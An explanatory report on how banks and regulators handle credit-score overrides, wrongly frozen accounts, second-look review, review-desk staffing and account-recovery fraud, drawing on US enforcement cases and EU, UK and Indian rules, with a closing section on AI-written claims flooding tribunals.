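None of these studies followed refused consumers through a reconsideration request, but together they support overrides that are based on information the software lacked and made by officers who gain nothing personally from approving. An officer who has only the software's data and a good feeling about the applicant should usually let the refusal stand.

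### Why supervisors watch override rates

The OCC (1997), the US regulator of national banks, listed "excessive overrides" among the misuses of credit scoring that its examiners had found. According to *Perspectives*, frequent overrides suggest that the scoring system doesn't match the bank's lending policy. If officers reverse 30% of refusals, for instance, a supervisor can learn little from the official cutoff about whom the bank accepts. *Perspectives* also warns that inconsistent overrides can lead to illegal discrimination, if similar applicants get different answers because of their race or sex.

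Bankers have shared a rule of thumb that examiners look more closely when overrides exceed 10%. An undated answer on BankersOnline, a trade website, calls this "word on the street" and warns that it isn't in the examination procedures. A bank that treated 10% as a cap could approve only 300 of its 3,000 low-scoring applicants and would have to refuse the rest, however strong their documents were.

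A moderate overall rate can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose 2,000 of the 3,000 applicants below the cutoff are white and 1,000 are Black, and officers approve 100 of the white applicants (5%) and 20 of the Black applicants (2%). The overall rate is still 4%. This can happen without anyone intending it. Officers may simply feel more at ease with some customers and spend more time telling them which documents to send.

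Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* recommends testing low-side overrides (approving applicants who don't meet the lender's policy) separately from high-side overrides (denying applicants who do). The company, which sells compliance services, advises lenders to compare how often each group gets an exception and how large the exceptions are. It considers a concentration of high-side overrides among legally protected groups especially risky, because those applicants qualified under the lender's own policy.

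### How much unequal treatment remains

Researchers disagree about how much lenders' discretion contributes to racial gaps in US mortgage refusals. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential application data, including recommendations from automated underwriting systems that don't use race. Minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means, and the software was less likely to approve them. The lender then made its own decision. Lenders often apply tougher standards than the software, so an applicant could pass the automated check and still be refused (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2021, an earlier draft of the paper).

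Risk factors in the data explained most of the difference in lenders' refusals, leaving a gap of 1–2 percentage points that could come from bias or from risks the researchers couldn't see. The software's recommendations help to separate the two. If race-blind software still treats two groups differently after researchers account for every risk factor in their data, it must be responding to something else in the files. Bhutta and colleagues found evidence of such hidden factors and concluded that they explain at least part of the gap.

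NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* summarises research which found that in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. The researchers estimated that between 0.74 million and 1.3 million more minority applicants would have been approved from 2009 to 2015 if loan officers had not discriminated.

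The disagreement depends largely on whether the applicants were comparable. The hidden risk factors found by Bhutta and colleagues are a reason to doubt the higher estimate, though they don't rule out bias by some lenders. Both results also concern refusals in general, which a gap in overrides barely affects. If the invented bank's 12,000 applicants were two-thirds white and one-third Black, its overrides would help 1.25% of all white applicants and 0.5% of all Black applicants. That adds only three-quarters of a percentage point to the overall gap in refusals, even though white applicants below the cutoff were two and a half times as likely to get an override.

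### Second-look reviews

A second-look review is a better response to unequal overrides than banning all overrides. The bank sends refused applications to another person before it notifies the applicants, so a second chance doesn't depend on knowing to ask for one. A ban would end the unequal treatment, but the electrician would have no way to get a refusal based on her score reversed.

*Perspectives* warns that a subjective second review may produce unlawful disparities unless the lender has clear guidelines and applies them consistently. The bank therefore has to decide in advance which applicants get a second review and what counts in their favour. It might review every application within 20 points of the cutoff, hide applicants' names, and give reviewers a short list of acceptable reasons for approval, such as a long record of paying rent on time. If 600 of the 3,000 applications are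 in that range and each takes 20 minutes, the reviews take 200 hours a year.

The electrician's tax returns aren't in the original file, so the reviewer should be able to ask for documents before deciding. People further below the cutoff also need a way to request a review, because a serious data error can lower a score by far more than 20 points.

The bank can then compare approval rates among reviewed applications. If two groups with similar scores and documents still get different results, it can check which reviewers and reasons account for the difference.

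### The right to human review in EU consumer credit

Since 20 November 2026, EU consumer credit rules have included a specific right to human review. Article 18(8) of Directive 2023/2225, as reproduced by Lawplayer, applies where a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". A consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She can also express her point of view and request a review.

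The word "involves" makes the directive's right to human intervention broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. Even after the SCHUFA ruling, a lender that often departs from the score could argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because its decisions aren't solely automated. Under the directive, the consumer has the right even if a loan officer weighed the score alongside other things.

The new rules cover loans of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" arrangements, according to Calea Europeană's *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (2026). They don't cover mortgages, and most existing contracts stay under the old rules.

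Applicants have a right to a review, but the reviewer may still refuse the loan. In Germany, lenders could previously approve an ordinary consumer loan if they had no serious doubts about the borrower, but they now have to find that repayment is likely, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026). A loan officer who wants to reverse a refusal therefore needs documents that support this finding. German law also now bars lenders from tying the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness to the number or share of applications approved, which removes one incentive for the kind of manipulation suspected in the car-loan study.

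An EU directive works through national laws, and many of these were late. Member states had to adopt them by 20 November 2025 and apply them a year later (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 states for not reporting complete legislation. On 1 October, it gave 16 of them two more months before it could take them to court (Infobae, *Bruselas da un ultimátum a España para adaptar las normas europeas*, 2026). The 16 included France, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands and Ireland.

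Some countries on that list were preparing laws. Ireland's regulations applied from 20 November, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). The Netherlands had consulted on a draft decree that included the right to an explanation and a review, according to Mondaq's *Implementation Decree CCD II And Consultation On The Commission Rules*. Spain's government had approved a draft law in January but had not given it final approval by October.

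Germany's law took effect on time. So did Austria's, according to Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *The Consumer Credit Amendment Act* (2026), and Greece's, according to Bernitsas' *Greece’s New Consumer Credit Framework Is Now In Force* (2026).

These delays matter because consumers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private bank. Where national law doesn't yet include the new right, a refused applicant has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and show that the decision was solely automated.

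## How banks release a wrongly frozen account quickly

A customer whose account is frozen may be unable to buy food or pay the rent that day, whereas one who is refused a loan still has her wages and savings. The customer with the frozen account can't easily switch banks either, because her money is stuck. To get it back, she first has to find out who can release it, which may not be her bank.

### Four kinds of restriction

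| Restriction | Who can lift it | What staff can usually tell the customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bank's own fraud hold | The bank | Which payment or deposit it is checking, what proof to send and when to expect an answer |
| A hold linked to a suspicion report | The bank, though in some countries it must first get the authorities' consent or wait for a fixed period to end | What proof to send and when to expect an update, but nothing that would reveal the report |
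| A court or police freeze | The court or agency that ordered it | Who ordered it, the reference number and how to contact them, unless the order is secret |
| Account closure | The bank | The closing date, how to collect the balance, how to complain and often the reason |

A bank employee can correct the bank's own mistakes in carrying out a court order, such as freezing the account of someone who shares a name with the person it concerns, but she can't overrule the court. In all other cases, she can help the customer most by providing the name of the agency and a reference number.

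Suspicion reports are harder to deal with. Banks in most countries must tell a government agency when they suspect that money comes from crime. The law generally bars them from telling the customer about the report, because a guilty customer could then move the money or destroy evidence. This secrecy also keeps innocent customers from contesting the report.

A US bank can't reveal that it filed a suspicious activity report, but the transactions behind the report aren't secret, so an employee can still ask a customer where a deposit came from. Filing a report also doesn't oblige the bank to freeze the account. Unless an agency or court has ordered the freeze, the bank can lift it.

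UK banks have less freedom to release frozen money. If a bank suspects that money is criminal property, it generally needs the National Crime Agency's consent before releasing it. The agency has seven working days to refuse. A refusal blocks the money for another 31 days, and a court can extend that by up to 186 days, so an innocent customer could wait more than seven months.

Staff can also reveal by accident that the bank has filed a report on a customer. If they explained every ordinary fraud hold but refused to explain holds where the bank had filed a report, customers would soon learn what a refusal meant. Giving everyone vague answers would avoid this but leave most customers unable to help resolve the hold. With a better script, staff tell customers in both situations only what the bank has restricted, which documents would help and when it will next contact them. The bank can also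 stop call-centre staff from seeing whether a report exists.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America issued prepaid cards for unemployment benefits in 12 states, including California. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) describes how the bank treated cardholders who reported that someone had stolen money from their cards. The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

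Until late September 2020, staff investigated such reports, for example by comparing the place of a withdrawal with the customer's home address, looking at cash machine footage or contacting the customer. After a surge of reports that summer, the bank introduced an automated filter with three indicators, which are not identified in the order. If a report matched any of them, the bank concluded that no theft had occurred and froze the account without investigating further.

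A frozen account could not receive new benefits. If a customer phoned to report a stolen $500 and the bank froze her account in response, she could lose the rest of her balance and next week's payment as well as the $500.

In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that identifying real fraud "would require a detailed review of specific accounts, which given the volume, is unmanageable". It went ahead with the filter anyway, and by June 2021 had relied on it alone to reject about 188,000 reports from more than 100,000 cardholders. It also applied the filter to more than 11,000 older reports from Californians it had already investigated and repaid, and took the money back.

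Because of a technical failure, the bank did not freeze accounts that the filter flagged between 4 October and 2 December 2020. When it noticed, it froze most of them around 17 December, up to ten weeks late. After that delay, the bank could hardly argue that the freezes were too urgent for it to check the accounts first.

Californians who tried to unfreeze their accounts met obstacles at almost every stage. The letters rejecting their theft reports did not mention the freeze. From December, the bank sent a separate letter several days after freezing an account, though some customers never received one. Customers spent hours on the phone, and some agents wrongly told them that the state had ordered the freeze. This was easy to believe because the state had ordered other freezes.

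People who got through to the bank generally learned that they had to prove their identity to the state's Employment Development Department instead. In July 2020, that agency had about 1,400 staff to answer an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 per employee. In August it answered and resolved 1% of calls. The bank met with the agency dozens of times that summer but did not mention the filter before using it.

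Until March 2021, customers could avoid the state agency only if their complaint of a particular hardship reached the bank's executives through a legislator, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. This shows that the bank was able to release accounts itself. But access depended on connections as well as need, so a customer facing eviction who knew no lawyer or reporter had to keep calling the agency.

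Customers went weeks or months without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession.

### Replacing the freeze with a block

On 18 March 2021, the bank began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts. No one could use a blocked card, so the change didn't help card thieves. But customers could now prove their identity directly to the bank, which then released the block.

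The bank still used the same filter, so there is no reason to think the filter made fewer mistakes. The process improved because the organisation that had stopped the customer could now also let her through. The main design lesson of the case is that whoever imposes a restriction should be able to lift it, using evidence that an honest customer can supply and a thief usually can't.

The block solved only part of the problem, because the bank had been using one filter to decide both whether the cardholder was genuine and whether someone had stolen her money. Proving her identity settles only the first question. Until 8 June, the bank still rejected theft reports based on the filter alone, so a customer could get her card working again in an afternoon but never recover the stolen $500.

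The CFPB therefore barred the bank from freezing benefit accounts or rejecting theft reports solely because of an automated filter. It also required the bank to let Californians try to verify their identity directly with the bank, including at a branch, unless the state had asked for the freeze or the law required them to verify it through the state.

### US Bank's slow identity checks

Direct verification can still fail if a bank runs it badly. US Bank, which issued similar cards in at least 19 states and the District of Columbia, checked customers' identities itself. But according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023), eligible customers whose accounts the bank froze between August and November 2020 waited a month or longer, on average, to get them back.

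At first the bank had many customers fax an identity card, a Social Security card and a tax document. Staff were slow to review the faxes, rejected some as illegible and sometimes gave wrong advice on correcting them, so people often had to fax everything again. In late September the bank introduced a phone tool that needed only a photo of the customer's ID and a selfie, but its agents kept telling many customers to use the fax until at least mid-November.

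In data from December 2020, half of the submissions through the phone tool failed, and customers did not get immediate feedback on what to fix until March 2021. The bank also kept freezing the accounts of customers who had already proved their identity. It could have avoided many of these repeat freezes by recording each successful check and ignoring the same warning sign for a set period, perhaps 90 days. A permanent exemption would be unwise because a thief could take over the account later.

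The OCC, which fined US Bank for the same conduct, also found that the bank had failed to tell some customers promptly about the freezes, according to BankersOnline's *U.S. Bank fined $30M for illegal conduct during pandemic*.

US Bank said in its defence that long holds had affected a small portion of cardholders and that it had prevented more than $375 million of fraud (quoted in Star Tribune, *U.S. Bank to pay $36M for blocking access to unemployment benefits*). Even if both claims are right, they mostly justify freezing suspicious accounts, while the CFPB's main complaint was about how hard it was to get an account unfrozen. A faster identity check would have released only the accounts of people who passed it, so the bank could probably still have prevented most of the fraud.

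### Wells Fargo's oversized freezes

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Wells Fargo covers account freezes from at least 2011 to October 2016. An automated system flagged suspicious accounts for employees to review, but the bank's usual response was too broad. If it believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts as well.

More than a million customers lost access to their money this way. They waited an average of at least two weeks before Wells Fargo closed their accounts and returned the funds. The order required the bank to pay each of them at least $150.

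Wells Fargo later began using item-level holds, which restrict only the suspect deposit. The CFPB required the bank to use these holds or another less restrictive measure wherever doing so was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. The bank could still block every payment when appropriate, for example if a thief had taken over the account.

### Which orders have ended early

The order against US Bank was due to last five years, until December 2028, but the CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) ended it after 21 months. The agency noted that the bank had paid its penalty and compensation and taken steps to prevent further violations. It also waived "any alleged non-compliance". The bank no longer has to keep testing its identity checks, including the phone tool, as the order had required.

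Wells Fargo (2025) announced in January 2025 that its order had ended, about 11 months before the three-year limit. The early end may have been routine, because the order could end 180 days after the bank confirmed that it had finished the required work, unless the CFPB objected. Wells Fargo did not say whether the order ended this way.

The OCC and the CFPB each issued an order against Bank of America over its benefit cards. The OCC ended its order in June 2026 (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*). The CFPB's order runs until at least July 2027 unless the agency ends it sooner, and its case page, *Bank of America, N.A*, listed no termination as of 24 June 2026.

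The laws behind the orders still apply to every bank. The orders added more detailed duties, such as checking identity at a branch or holding a single deposit, but each order bound only the bank it named. Other banks can adopt these duties voluntarily.

### A release procedure with target times

A bank could combine these remedies in one procedure for its own fraud holds. The targets here are suggestions, not legal deadlines.

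| Step | Suggested target |
| --- | --- |
| Tell the customer what is on hold and what to do | 5 minutes |
| Check her identity directly | 1 hour by app or phone at any time of day, or the same day at a branch |
| Release undisputed or essential money | As soon as she passes the identity check |
| Give the case to a named reviewer | 9 am on the next working day |
| Decide, or explain what is still missing | 24 hours after her documents arrive |
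| End the hold automatically unless someone renews it | 3 working days |
| Repair fees and missed payments | 1 working day after release |

The bank should send the notice to contact details it had on file before the suspicious activity began, because a thief may have just changed the phone number. The message should ask the customer to call the number on her card. It should not include a link, because fraudsters send fake security alerts with links, and getting real ones from the bank teaches customers to click.

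The effect of the identity check depends on why the bank imposed the hold. If the bank suspected that someone else was using the card, passing the check usually resolves that suspicion, and the bank should lift the hold. If the bank was suspicious of a deposit, passing the check gives the customer access to the rest of her money while she gathers evidence about the deposit.

Sometimes the bank doubts the whole account, perhaps because it suspects someone opened it under a stolen name. No part of the balance is then clearly undisputed, but the bank can still reduce the harm from the freeze. It could pay the rent directly to a landlord whom the account has paid for the past year, since a thief gains little from that. It could also hand over a small amount of cash at a branch after checking the customer's ID in person.

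The named reviewer and whoever covers for her need the authority to release the money. Without a named reviewer, a customer who calls four times may have to explain the same deposit to four agents.

If holds expire automatically, customers get their money back even when the bank forgets their case. A thief could wait out the three days, so the bank can warn a manager before any large hold expires and let a second employee renew it. That employee should have to record a specific reason, such as an unanswered question to another bank, because otherwise employees would soon renew holds without thinking. The expiry rule can't override a court order or a waiting period set by law, and it works only if the bank has enough reviewers for the number of holds it imposes.

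Banks can easily neglect to repair the harm a freeze caused, because a customer who has her money back may stop complaining. The bank can see from its records which payments failed during the hold. It should resend those she still wants, refund its own fees without waiting for her to ask, and cover late charges from other companies. It can also write to her landlord or lender to confirm that it caused the missed payment, which costs almost nothing and may protect her home or credit record.

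### One case from hour zero

In this invented case, a teacher has $2,400 of wages in her account. She sells her car, and the buyer sends her $6,000. Her rent of $1,500 is due to leave the account on Thursday morning.

| Hour | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (Tuesday, 6 pm) | The bank's software flags the $6,000 because the sender's account is new. It stops all outgoing payments and sends the teacher a text and an email |
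| 0.5 | An $85 insurance payment fails |
| 1 | She calls the number on her card and passes the identity check. The bank releases her $2,400 but keeps holding the $6,000 |
| 3 | She uploads the sale contract and her messages with the buyer |
| 15 (Wednesday, 9 am) | A named reviewer reads them and asks the buyer's bank to confirm the payment |
| 23 (Wednesday, 5 pm) | The reviewer tells the teacher that the other bank hasn't replied |
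| 39 (Thursday, 9 am) | Her rent goes out as usual |
| 63 (Friday, 9 am) | The buyer's bank confirms that its customer made the payment |
| 64 (Friday, 10 am) | The reviewer releases the $6,000, eight hours before the hold would have expired |
| 66 (Friday, noon) | The bank resends the insurance payment, refunds its $35 fee and pays the insurer's $10 late charge |

The teacher waited nearly three days for the car money, and a faster reviewer would not have helped much because the delay was at the other bank. She could still pay her rent because her own bank released her wages in the first hour. If it had frozen everything for two weeks, the average at Wells Fargo, the rent payment would have failed on Thursday.

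If the buyer had instead paid from a hacked account, the bank would still be holding the $6,000 and could return it to its owner. Releasing the wages would not have lost any of the stolen money, because they had nothing to do with the theft.

If the software had flagged a new phone and a new address, the bank should instead ask the teacher to come to a branch with her ID, because a thief who controls her phone might pass a phone check in her place. If she went on Wednesday morning, she would still have a day to spare before the rent was due.

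If the hold had started on a Friday evening, the reviewer wouldn't have seen the case until Monday. The teacher could still have used her wages all weekend if somebody was there to check her identity. A bank on a tight budget should therefore staff identity checks around the clock before it pays reviewers to work weekends.

### US and UK rules

Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a bank generally has ten business days to investigate an unauthorised transfer after a customer reports it. It can take up to 45 days, or 90 in some cases, if it provisionally credits the customer with the disputed amount. The customer can then use that money while the bank investigates.

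Federal law sets no general deadline for a bank to release money it has frozen on suspicion of fraud. The teacher's bank has a deadline if a thief takes $2,400 from her, but if the bank freezes that money, she has to rely on her contract, a complaint or the broad ban on unfair practices. The CFPB enforced that ban against Bank of America almost two years after the freezes began.

UK law is more specific about some kinds of restriction. Since October 2024, a bank that has reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster has tricked a customer into making a payment can delay it until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the instruction. The bank must generally tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it, and it must cover any resulting interest or charges.

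Another UK reform, in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, covers accounts that contain both suspect and ordinary money. If a bank holds back at least the value of the suspected criminal property, it can let the customer use the rest of her balance without first seeking consent. A bank that suspected the teacher's $6,000 could still let her spend her wages. The Act doesn't require banks to do this.

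The UK has also made it harder for payment providers to close accounts without explanation. Under rules that took effect on 28 April 2026, providers must generally give 90 days' notice, up from two months (Taylor Wessing, 2025). They must also give reasons specific enough for the customer to understand the decision, and mention any right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, according to the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee. The rules cover online payment companies as well as banks (DLA Piper, *Terminating payment services*, 2025).

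These rules have exceptions and apply only to open-ended contracts made on or after that date, so they don't protect someone who opened her account in 2020. The longer notice also helps only if the account still works. A customer can use the 90 days to open another account and move her direct debits, but not if her bank has frozen the money she needs to move.

### The EU's payment reform

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive lets a bank block a card or another means of payment on suspicion of fraud. The bank must tell the customer why, before the block if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless an explanation would compromise security or break another law. It must lift the block once the reasons for it no longer exist, but the directive sets no deadline for checking whether they still do. These rules cover means of payment, so they are less useful to someone whose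 bank has put a hold on a deposit.

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a replacement, the Payment Services Regulation, in November 2025. It would make banks liable for some customers' losses if their fraud prevention falls short, and would give customers access to human support, not only a chatbot. A bank that has to pay for more of the fraud it misses has a reason to lower its threshold for stopping payments. That would stop more honest payments too, so more customers would need to reach a person who can release them. The new rules will not apply until well after formal adoption, and the directive remains in force until then.

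### India's cybercrime holds

In India, many holds begin with a police report. A fraud victim reports a payment to a national system, and banks hold the money as it moves from one account to another. This can affect people who had no part in the fraud, such as a shopkeeper whose customer paid with stolen money.

*Problem With CFCFRMS* (Kushwaha, 2026) describes an architecture firm in Kochi, India, whose bank put holds of more than 1.35 million rupees (roughly $15,000) on two of its accounts without notice. The bank said only that a police cyber unit in Mumbai had ordered the holds after a complaint from a man in Gujarat. It gave the firm the investigating officer's contact details but did little else to help. The firm knew who could release its money, but that person worked in another state, and the firm still didn't know enough about the complaint to answer it.

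The Ministry of Home Affairs issued a procedure in January 2026 that addresses some of these problems. Banks must lift holds on sums below 50,000 rupees (less than $600) within 90 days if no court or restoration order exists, according to Business Standard (2026). People with wrongly frozen accounts can also take a complaint through three levels of review. Pinkcity Post's *Cyber fraud probes* (2026) reported from Rajasthan that by May they could do this online instead of visiting an office.

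In a ruling reported in August 2026, the Allahabad High Court told banks to follow the ministry's procedure. It also ruled that once investigators have identified a specific disputed amount, a bank can't freeze more than that, according to Upadhyay (2026), in *Cyber Fraud*. This is close to what the CFPB required of Wells Fargo, and it would let a shopkeeper who had received one suspect payment use the rest of his takings.

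The automatic release is a safeguard for small sums, because the customer doesn't have to persuade anybody. But it takes 90 days, compared with the three days suggested above for a bank's own holds, and a day labourer may not be able to manage without 40,000 rupees for that long. The Kochi firm would not qualify, because the sum on hold was about 27 times the limit. It would still have to win its money back through the complaints process or in court.

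## Handling volume and fraud on the second route

A bank can promise an answer within 24 hours only if it has enough reviewers. Managers often object that human review costs too much and that an easier route will attract the people the automated check is meant to stop. Both objections are partly right. A review desk that has too many cases, or whose staff believe every caller, soon stops working for honest customers too.

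### Staffing the review desk

In this invented example, a bank's customers contest 600 freezes a day. Each review takes 25 minutes, so reviewing them all would take 250 hours. The bank has 30 reviewers, who each spend 6.5 hours a day on cases after breaks, training and meetings. Together they have 195 hours, enough to clear 468 cases.

The other 132 cases each day join a backlog. After 30 working days, 3,960 cases are waiting, and a customer who joins the queue will wait about 8.5 working days (3,960/468) before anyone opens her file. A route that passed the timing test in its first week now fails for anyone whose rent is due next week, even if every reviewer has worked quickly and decided well.

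Thirty-nine reviewers could keep up with new cases (250/6.5 = 38.5), but they would barely reduce the backlog. Clearing it within another 30 working days would take 47 reviewers.

If review costs $60 an hour, the bank needs to spend $15,000 a day, or $25 a case. If an unreversed wrongful freeze costs an honest customer $500 on average, the reviews are worth their cost when more than 5% of them reverse a wrongful freeze. But a bank that counted only its own costs would still hire too few reviewers, because the customer bears the $500 loss.

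### Why waits rise before the team is full

Thirty-nine reviewers are enough only if no day brings more cases than average. This table shows how long teams of different sizes would take to clear the backlog if a faulty software update brought in 300 extra cases on one day.

| Reviewers | Share of capacity in use | Spare capacity per day | Working days to clear 300 extra cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
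| 39 | 98.6% | 8 cases | 36 |
| 40 | 96.2% | 24 cases | 12.5 |
| 42 | 91.6% | 55 cases | 5.4 |
| 45 | 85.5% | 102 cases | 2.9 |

Recovery time is the size of the surge divided by the spare capacity, so it rises sharply as spare capacity approaches zero. If one of the 39 reviewers is ill, the other 38 clear only 593 cases a day and the backlog starts growing again.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for a single reviewer. If cases arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average wait before she starts on a case is

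*t* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *t* is the average time per case and *u* is the share of her working time that cases take up. With 25-minute cases, the wait is 100 minutes when she is busy 80% of the time, 225 minutes at 90%, and 475 minutes at 95%. People who share one queue among several reviewers wait much less, because a long case holds up only one reviewer, but their waits also climb steeply near full capacity.

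A manager who treats idle reviewers as waste will cause delays. Reviewers can spend quiet hours checking a random sample of uncontested refusals, and drop that work when the queue grows.

A bank can also shrink its backlog by redefining it, without resolving any cases. In 2026 the CFPB decided to count a consumer complaint as backlogged only after it has waited more than 30 calendar days, according to Mondaq's *The Bureau Moves To Clean Up A Complaint System*. By that definition, the invented bank's backlog would fall from 3,960 cases to zero. Separating overdue cases from routine ones is reasonable, but the cutoff has to reflect the harm that waiting causes, and 30 days is far too long for a frozen account.

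### Ways to shorten the queue

Preventing wrongful refusals is usually the best remedy. Suppose 150 of the bank's 600 daily cases come from customers who have recently moved. If the bank updates its address data, its 30 reviewers can handle the remaining 450. If it raises its threshold instead, it will let more fraud through. But the simplest cases tend to disappear first, and if the remaining 450 take 27 minutes on average, the reviewers can clear only 433 a day and will fall behind again.

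US insurers have room for this kind of improvement. At Duly Health and Care, a large Illinois practice, administrative errors such as missing records had caused about 60% of the denials overturned on appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times. UnitedHealthcare says it is cutting the authorizations it requires by 30%, but it abolished prior authorization in the 1990s and brought it back a decade later. Some clinics have yet to benefit from the industry's reforms. The Iowa Clinic still employs about 30 people to handle authorization requests, as many as last year.

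Sorting cases by urgency protects the people who would suffer most from waiting, though it adds no capacity. If 60 of the 600 cases are urgent, the bank can answer them the same day, and everyone else waits about 9.7 days instead of 8.5. Customers may learn to call everything urgent, so the bank can ask for a date and a reason, such as rent due on Thursday. It also has to move older cases up the queue, because an ordinary case can become urgent while it waits.

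Sorting by merit is riskier. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) proposes models that predict whether law or policy supports an appeal, so that regulators can resolve wrongful denials sooner. But Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, warn that a tool trained on an insurer's past decisions may treat its old mistakes as correct. A low score that keeps an appeal at the bottom of the pile is another automated barrier for the patient. An insurer could use such predictions to speed up appeals that are likely to succeed, as long as it also limits how long the others wait.

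Another option is to approve a case automatically if nobody decides it by a deadline, so that the organisation bears the consequences of its own delays. At the invented bank, about 132 cases a day would eventually be approved without review. If 40% of contested freezes were justified, about 53 of those approvals would be mistakes. The bank could accept that for small sums but not for large transfers it can't recover. Fraudsters would also have a reason to submit many cases at once so that more passed the deadline. A manager worried about the deadline might order staff to reject every undecided case the day before, so a rejection should prevent automatic approval only if it addresses the customer's evidence.

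Finally, the bank can freeze fewer accounts when reviewers fall behind. For example, once the queue exceeds a day's work, it could raise the threshold for small sums until they catch up. An insurer could suspend prior authorization for its cheapest treatments. The number of refusals would then depend on how many the organisation can correct. But fraud often comes in waves, so reviewers may be overloaded just when the bank most needs automated freezes. The bank should keep secret the queue length that triggers the change, never relax checks on large transfers, and train extra staff to help during a surge.

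### Why impostors target account recovery

The fraud objection is strongest when the second route gives someone control of an account. Account recovery exists for customers who have lost their usual proof of identity, such as a phone or password, which an impostor also lacks. Help-desk staff want to help, and their managers may judge them by how quickly they finish calls. Security questions often rely on facts, such as a date of birth, that relatives know and criminals can buy.

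An account is only as secure as the easiest way into it. If an online check stops 999 of every 1,000 impostors but the help desk stops only 950, impostors will call the help desk.

Making everyone repeat the original check is a poor solution, because it fails the same honest people again. Suppose face-matching software rejects 4% of honest customers, and three-quarters of those fail a second attempt because their photo is still ten years old. That leaves 3% locked out. If an employee who compares each rejected customer with her ID in person wrongly turns away only 5% of them, 0.2% stay locked out. The bank should choose evidence that doesn't depend on whatever went wrong:

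| What went wrong | Evidence to try instead |
| --- | --- |
| The customer has lost her phone | Photo ID at a branch |
| The software can't match her face | An employee's comparison of her face with her ID, in person |
| Her address doesn't match the records | A tenancy agreement or a letter from her employer |
| She has no photo ID | Someone whose identity the bank has checked vouches for her, as the US identity standard allows |

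In-person checks also discourage impostors, who have to appear on camera and can visit only one branch at a time. But some customers can't travel, so the bank may need to arrange home visits.

The bank can restore access in stages. For the first 48 hours after recovery, it could let the customer receive wages, pay companies she has paid before, and withdraw money or send it to anyone else, up to $500 in total. It would delay larger transfers and alert her using the contact details it had before the recovery request. Even if one recovery in 50 went to an impostor, the bank would lose at most $10 per recovery on average during that time. An honest customer would hardly notice the limit unless she was buying a car or a house, in which case she could bring her ID to a branch.

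These limits work only if employees can't waive them for a persuasive caller. Managers should also not mark employees down for the extra time they spend checking who is calling.

### The flood of AI-written claims

Honest people can overload a second route too, now that AI has made claims so easy to write. Justice Adam Hatcher, head of Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, tested this by telling a chatbot that he had lost his job. Within ten minutes he had an application ready to file, and he could have had a witness statement a minute later, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI funding cuts hit* (2026). He said the chatbot "invents the whole story" from a few basic facts. At the hypothetical bank, a reviewer would need 25 minutes to handle a claim that a customer had produced in ten.

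The tribunal received 44,039 cases in the ten months to April 2026, almost as many as in the whole previous year, which was itself a record. The Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) forecasts that total workload will have risen by more than 70% in three years. Hatcher calls it "the only reasonable inference" that AI is the main cause, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. The labour market doesn't explain the rise, according to Wolters Kluwer (2026), and about 40% of applicants surveyed in research for the tribunal reported using AI. But nobody has measured how many of them would have filed without it.

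Some of these claims are weak. The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* (2026) describes a tenant in New Zealand who used AI to claim $40,000 over problems such as a broken dryer. He won only $80, but he was still owed something. *What does the FWC’s new AI guidance mean?* (McNamara, 2026) reports that a man without a lawyer recently won a case at Australia's Fair Work Commission that he had built with the help of AI. The tribunal's research found that AI can improve access to justice but can also encourage people with poorly supported cases.

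The CFPB's complaint system has had a much larger increase in volume. Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reports that complaints more than doubled, from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025. Most concern credit reports. The CFPB attributes the increase to several overlapping causes, including credit repair firms, social media influencers, AI tools, and businesses that dispute accurate information to raise people's credit scores.

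People have a reason to dispute even accurate information, because a credit agency must delete whatever it can't verify by the deadline. FrankonFraud's *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun* (2026), a fraud blogger's own analysis, found that complaints copied from templates won corrections at more than twice the rate of other complaints. Sellers charged as little as $5 for the templates, and one person filed a complaint without replacing the placeholder for their name.

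But the three largest credit agencies closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Consumer advocates quoted by the National Consumer Law Center (2026) argue that making it harder to complain only hides the errors. Neither side can prove its case from these totals, because the agencies used the category inconsistently, according to the CFPB, and an agency may delete a genuine debt because checking it would cost more. To settle the question, someone would have to check whether the disputed information was true in a random sample of complaints.

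### AI on both sides of a medical appeal

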